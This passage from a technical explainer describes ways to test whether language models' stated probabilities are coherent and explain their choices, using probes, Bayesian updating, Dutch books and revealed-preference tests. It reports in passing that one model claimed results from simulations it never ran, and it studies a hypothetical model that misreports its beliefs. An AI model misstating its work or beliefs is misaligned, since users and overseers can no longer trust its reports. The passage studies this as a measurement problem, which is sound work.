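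The same study includes an intervention that needs no access to activations. The models said they wanted to explore, but they mostly chose experiments close to those they had already seen. The researchers removed the list of earlier results from two models' prompts and gave the models a statistical tool that could recommend experiments. The models then chose far more uncertain options, which matched their stated intention more closely. Part of this change may be mechanical, because the researchers also stopped the models from using the tool to exclude options by name. Still, it suggests that the list of results had led the models to explore less than they said they intended.

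### Choosing a signal

The right signal depends on what the tester can see and how the answer will be used. With ordinary access to a commercial model, the stated probability is usually the only direct signal, and its format matters. Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions, which made the numerical scale useless there, while the ten-step scale still distinguished between answers. A tester who can ask many questions can also infer a latent belief from the answers, as Smolin and Wilder do.

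Such a tester can still intervene by editing the prompt, as in the example of the drug that makes undetected kidney disease more harmful but no more likely. To look for the inclination that Kumaran found in ratings of answers, the tester could describe a clinic whose staff take pride in ordering tests. If the model then recommended more tests and also stated higher probabilities, those probabilities would partly reflect that inclination.

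When token probabilities are available, the tester should record them before the prompt mentions the decision and recalibrate them on separate cases. They are a good choice for models that answer directly, but for a model that reasons first, it matters when they are measured. On one set of hard questions, Kumaran found that they scored 0.52 at telling right answers from wrong ones when taken 95% of the way through the reasoning, and 0.58 when taken after the reasoning was complete.

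A tester with access to a model's weights can steer the model by adding a pattern to its internal activations, then check whether the stated probability and the choice change together. The pattern should come from prompts that don't mention the decision. If only the choice changes, the pattern affects something that the stated probability leaves out. The tester should also try a random pattern of the same size. If it has much effect on either the probability or the choice, the model may just be sensitive to disturbance.

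### What a probe trained on the truth brings with it

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Kumaran's two classifiers, one for correctness and one for the decision, are examples. A probe trained on patients whose diagnosis is known learns from the diagnoses as well as from the model, so its predictions may not show what the model itself believes about kidney disease.

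To process a description, a model has to represent its contents, including the patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes. A probe trained on thousands of diagnoses can learn from those labels that older diabetic patients more often have kidney disease. It would then predict the disease well even if the model had never connected age and diabetes with it.

This could also make a sufficiency test misleading, because a very accurate probe, like a very accurate report, would pass even if the model never used the number. In Kumaran's probes of Gemma 4, the direction that best separated right answers from wrong ones was almost exactly perpendicular to the one that separated kept answers from withheld ones. A tester who looked only for a direction that tracked correctness would have found one with almost no connection to the decision to keep or withhold an answer.

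One check is to train the same kind of classifier on the patients' recorded facts, without the language model. If it predicts the disease as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model had computed the risk. Another option is to train the probe on the model's stated probabilities instead of the diagnoses. This prevents the probe from learning outside medical knowledge, but it will also learn any distortion in the stated probabilities, such as every one being half what it should be.

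## Checking whether the probabilities agree with one another

The tests so far compare a model's stated probability with something else, such as a choice, an outcome or an internal signal. A tester can also compare the stated probabilities with each other. Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% chance of having chronic kidney disease and, in another conversation, gives the same patient a 20% chance of having advanced chronic kidney disease. Anyone with the advanced disease has chronic kidney disease, so the two numbers can't both be right.

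Probabilities that disagree with one another could still explain what the model does. The model might recommend a blood test whenever the first probability is high enough and a specialist whenever the second is. Each decision would then pass the sufficiency and monotonicity tests, which use only one probability per patient.

A model's probabilities can also agree with one another without explaining its choices. For example, a model could copy all its probabilities from a published risk table, so that they agree perfectly, and then recommend the test to whichever patients ask for it.

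### Averaging over what the model has not been told

Suppose a description doesn't mention whether the patient has diabetes, and the model puts the chance of kidney disease at 20%. In separate conversations, it puts the chance of diabetes at 25%, the chance of kidney disease at 30% if the patient is diabetic, and at 10% if not. Weighting the last two answers by how likely each situation is gives

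$$0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.15.$$

The law of total probability requires the direct answer to equal this average, but the model's direct answer differs from it by five percentage points. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the direct answer is just high enough to justify a test, while the average is too low.

Yamin and colleagues ran this check on their four diagnosis tasks. They divided each gap by the direct answer, which gives 25% in the example, and took the median over patients. For comparison, they trained separate random forests on the correct probabilities, with and without the hidden attribute. These forests also disagree somewhat, which shows how much inconsistency ordinary estimation error produces. The language models were typically much more inconsistent than the forests.

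No model was consistently the best. GPT-5 at high effort had no clear lead on this test, although its diagnoses revealed the least beyond its stated probabilities on average. Yamin and colleagues conclude that doing well on the decision tests doesn't imply doing well on this one. Four models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated, but enough to show that a tester can't substitute one result for the other.

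The comparison with the forests is somewhat unfair because a trained forest gives the same answer every time, whereas these models' answers vary by about nine points when a question is repeated. If each of the four answers in the example varied independently by that much, the median gap would be about eight points even for a model with perfectly coherent underlying beliefs. Averaging five answers to each question would reduce the gap to about 3.5 points.

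### Noise or a standing contradiction

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asks some of the questions in three wordings to distinguish unstable answers from conflicting judgements. If a model's direct answer is above the average in one wording and below it in another, its answers are merely unstable. If the gap stays the same in every wording, the model's judgements conflict.

In each item, the model has to infer a hidden fact from records. For instance, it might read reports on a claim from up to three sources, along with each source's past reports, and have to judge whether one of the sources is careful. Potash asked for the direct probability, the probability of each hidden possibility, and the probability of the event given each possibility, all in separate conversations. The gap between the direct answer and the average is measured in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are log(p/(1 −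 p)). In the kidney example, the gap between 20% and 15% is 0.35 on this scale.

To estimate the persistent part, Potash averaged each item's gap r over the three wordings, squared the result, averaged over items and subtracted what noise would contribute:

$$\text{persistent}^2 = \text{mean of } \bar r^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3},$$

where σ² is the variance of the gap between wordings of the same item.

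| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Noise from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because squaring gives extra weight to a few large contradictions. DeepSeek V4-Pro is nearly exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's and leave most of Gemini's.

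For the two most coherent models, the average gap is under 2 percentage points. This is much better than the older models' result in the diagnosis tasks, but many of these items are easier in that they state every rate the model needs. On the synthetic items that do so, no model's average gap exceeded 5.5 points. On the hardest items, which described the evidence only in words and asked about claims with several parts, the gap reached 64 points for Gemini and 80 for Haiku. A kidney patient's description also leaves out the rates, so the low figures may not carry over to medical judgements.

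A tester can use these gaps to learn something about accuracy without knowing any outcomes. Within each model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap was larger (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since two answers that disagree can't both be correct.

It is less clear whether to trust a model's direct estimate for a whole population or the average of its estimates for subgroups. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that averaging gave better results. Potash found that this depends on the model. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the average was usually closer to the truth, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct estimate had the smaller mean error.

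### Updating on new evidence

Coherence also governs how a probability should change. Suppose the model gives the kidney patient a 15% chance of disease, then learns that the patient has protein in the urine. It has said that 60% of similar patients with the disease would have this finding, and 20% of those without it. Bayes' rule then requires

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.15}{0.60 \times 0.15 + 0.20 \times 0.85} \approx 0.35.$$

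If the model answers 60%, it has overreacted by its own standards, whatever the true risk is.

Pal and colleagues tested this with the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which contains patients' measurements and diagnoses. They split each patient's measurements at random into two sets. The model gave a prior probability of diabetes after seeing the first set, then a posterior after seeing the second set in the next turn of the same conversation. The researchers also asked the model how likely the second set would be if the patient had diabetes, and how likely if the patient didn't. They used those answers to calculate the posterior implied by Bayes' rule.

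Pal and colleagues measured the difference between the stated and implied posteriors as an average squared gap. It was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six. An average of 0.06 corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 points, roughly the gap produced by an answer of 60% in the kidney example. The 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash corresponds to a typical gap of 50 points. But squaring gives large errors more weight, and the largest average difference the paper reports is 30 points, so the gaps were probably very uneven across patients.

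The implied posterior is only as accurate as the answers used to calculate it. Estimating how likely a particular combination of blood glucose, age and weight would be in a diabetic is much harder than saying whether the patient has diabetes. A model could update sensibly and still show a large gap because it answered the harder question badly.

That objection doesn't apply to another of their findings. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately than the prior did, so the extra measurements seemed to make the probabilities worse. How Pal and colleagues measured confidence may be partly responsible. The models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, so the researchers used the token probabilities of "T" and "F". Such probabilities are often too extreme, and if the extra measurements made them more extreme, a model could get better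 at telling who had diabetes while its squared error rose.

### Whether Bayes' rule gives better answers

For all models but GPT-4o, the posterior calculated by Bayes' rule was also more accurate than the one the model gave. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) often found the opposite. They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the tasks that used the resulting beliefs.

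They attribute this to errors in the models' probabilistic picture of the world, which exact calculation carries through to the answer. Suppose two findings each triple the odds of kidney disease but always occur together, so the second adds nothing. A model that treats them as unrelated and applies Bayes' rule exactly will go from 15% to 61%, when the correct answer is 35%. A model that habitually underreacts to the second finding may end up closer to the correct answer, even though its answers contradict its own likelihoods. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a failed updating test that replacing the model's answer with a calculated one would help.

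More capable models seem to update their probabilities more consistently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this for larger models that had only been pretrained. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used two games to show that reasoning before answering also makes a large difference.

In the first game, Twenty Questions, a model tried to identify an animal. The researchers compared its beliefs after each answer with those implied by its own judgements of how likely that answer was for each animal. In the second, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight invented proteins from experimental results, and the prompt supplied all the necessary statistics. Without reasoning, all five models departed substantially from Bayes' rule after only a few results. By the end, they assigned the right answer a probability that was on average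 more than 30 points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did.

With reasoning turned on, three newer models nearly matched the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld. In Twenty Questions, one of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a harder version of ProteinWorld that had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

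ProteinWorld mostly tests whether a model can calculate with numbers it has been given. Twenty Questions comes closer to testing whether the model's own beliefs are consistent with one another. Pal and colleagues asked for single-character answers, which leave no room for visible reasoning, so their results may understate how well models update when they can work through the evidence first.

A model's beliefs can also drift without new evidence. By the law of iterated expectation, its current probability should equal the expected value of its later probabilities. *From Drift to Coherence* had models generate a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question and found that their beliefs drifted early in the series, breaking this rule.

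### Bets that lose whatever happens

Searching for a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together are certain to lose money, tests all these requirements at once. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, exactly one of two events must happen, and someone assigns them probabilities of 60% and 50%. To that person, a ticket that pays $1 if the first event happens is worth 60 cents, and the same kind of ticket on the second event is worth 50 cents. The person therefore pays $1.10 for both tickets and always gets back $1.

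Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution could produce them. A tester can therefore look for the most profitable Dutch book instead of checking each rule separately. If no Dutch book exists, the probabilities are coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this check using stock returns. They gave 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a given range. Four ranges covered every possible return. Alone or combined, these ranges form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The models judged each event in a separate conversation.

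In one case, the model gave these answers, where the return is in units of its recent standard deviation:

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket |

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, but they add up to only 0.7833. A trader who makes the bets in the table pays 0.2611 and receives 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third on one of the tickets bought and pays a third on the ticket sold. Otherwise, no ticket pays. In both cases the trader keeps the difference of about 0.011.

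With 14 events, finding the best combination by hand would be tedious, but a linear program does it quickly. If p_i is the stated probability of event i, b_i is the stake on it (negative for a ticket sold), and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, the program solves

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The inner minimum is the trader's profit in the worst outcome. The limit on total stakes stops the trader from increasing this profit indefinitely by betting more.

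The answer is also the smallest number x for which the tester can make the stated probabilities coherent by moving each one by at most x. This meaning is easier to relate to decisions. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 is enough.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the answers coherent would therefore require changing them by an average of about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral. An inconsistency as large as Mistral's could easily put its stated probability above or below a decision threshold depending on which of several equivalent questions the user asked.

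The models differed far less in accuracy. Their average squared errors were all between 0.197 and 0.216, perhaps because the next day's return is hard for anyone to predict. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models.

### How much depends on the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar studied how the prompt affected the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities. The model gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation wasn't the main problem. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence. Adding a news headline about the company increased it significantly, as did some remarks that should have made no difference. One of the largest increases came when the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

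A remark like that could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards 70%. If an event and its opposite should have probabilities of 40% and 60%, and the remark moves each a fifth of the way to 70%, the model will give 46% and 62%, which add up to 108%. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test this explanation, but a tester could check whether all the answers moved towards 70%.

Filbry and colleagues also found that asking related questions together made models' answers more coherent. They tried to build Dutch books from forecasts about politics, technology and other public events. When a model answered the questions in separate conversations, they usually succeeded in more than half the scenarios. When it answered them in the same conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

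Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting set of beliefs shared between conversations. The first claim seems right, but the second is harder to establish, because a model that sees its earlier answers can make the next one fit without having a settled view. Potash's strongest models also stayed coherent across separate conversations, so separating the questions doesn't always produce contradictions. But Potash's prompts supplied the relevant records each time, whereas a model asked about next year's politics has to select what evidence to consider.

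The guaranteed profits don't show that anyone could take money from these models. A trader would need the model to accept bets at its stated probabilities, and the models in Pal and colleagues' betting study often bet against their stated beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar treat the profit only as a measure of incoherence, and note that a model's answers may not meaningfully correspond to its beliefs.

### Testing choices without asking for a probability

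*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a test that uses only the model's choices, unlike Dutch-book tests, which use only its stated probabilities. The tester has the model divide a budget between investments that pay off in different outcomes, and repeats this at different prices. The tester then checks whether one set of beliefs about the outcomes and one utility function that isn't risk-loving could together have produced all the purchases.

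For the kidney patient, one kind of ticket could pay $1 if the patient is ill, and another kind could pay $1 if the patient is healthy. The model has $100 to spend each time.

| Price of "ill" ticket | Price of "healthy" ticket | "Ill" tickets bought | "Healthy" tickets bought | Implied chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 80 cents | 180 | 80 | At least 20% |
| 40 cents | 60 cents | 70 | 120 | At most 40% |
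| 10 cents | 90 cents | 55 | 105 | At most 10% |

The last column follows from how a buyer should spend the final cent. If μ is the believed chance of disease and u′ is the value of a little more money, the best purchase satisfies

$$\frac{\mu\,u'(x_{\text{ill}})}{(1-\mu)\,u'(x_{\text{healthy}})} = \frac{\text{price of "ill"}}{\text{price of "healthy"}}.$$

An extra dollar is worth no more to a buyer when they have more money than when they have less. So a buyer who chooses to have more money if the patient is ill than if the patient is not must think illness is at least as likely as implied by the prices, which is 20% in the first row.

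Any belief between 20% and 40% could explain the first two purchases, but the third rules them all out. A buyer who thinks the chance of illness is at least 20% wouldn't buy fewer "ill" tickets than "healthy" ones when "ill" tickets cost only 10 cents. So no belief, combined with any permitted utility function, fits all three rows.

Andrews uses a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that extends this reasoning to any number of outcomes and purchases. The tester links comparisons between holdings into chains in which every outcome and every purchase appears equally often on each side, then multiplies the corresponding price ratios. If the product exceeds 1 for any chain, the choices fail. For the first and third rows, the product is (20/80) × (90/10), or 2.25, so those choices fail. If no chain's product exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees that some belief and utility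 function explain every purchase.

Since a language model's choices vary, a tester also needs to know how serious a failure is. Andrews suggests counting one holding as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by some factor no greater than 1. The score is the largest factor at which the violations disappear, so a model with no violations scores 1. The three purchases in the table score 0.52, because the violation disappears only when the 105 tickets shrink to 55 or fewer.

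This method could expose misreporting that the sufficiency and monotonicity tests miss. For example, the model that halves its probabilities reports 15% when it believes 30%. If it made only the first two purchases in the table, they would show that it was acting on a belief between 20% and 40%, a range that excludes the reported 15%. The model would still pass the test itself, because its purchases are consistent, so the tester would have to compare them with the report to find the problem. Like the tests with stated odds, this comparison assumes that the model tries to maximize the imaginary money.

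The test is stricter than the search for a perturbed utility maximizer in one respect, because it assumes the buyer chooses the best portfolio exactly. It can also reject preferences that many people consider reasonable. Someone who dislikes bets with unknown odds may refuse both sides of a bet on the patient's illness while accepting similar bets on a coin toss, and no single probability explains those choices. Economists call this ambiguity aversion and have developed versions of the test that allow for it.

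Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on people in *Ever since Ellsberg*. Their subjects' choices were as consistent with expected utility under unknown odds as under known odds, although theories that depart from expected utility could potentially explain more about the choices made under unknown odds. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no test of this kind on language models' choices. In a first experiment, researchers could offer a model the same tickets on many kidney patients and ask for each patient's risk in a separate conversation. They could then count how often the stated risk falls within the range implied by the model's purchases.
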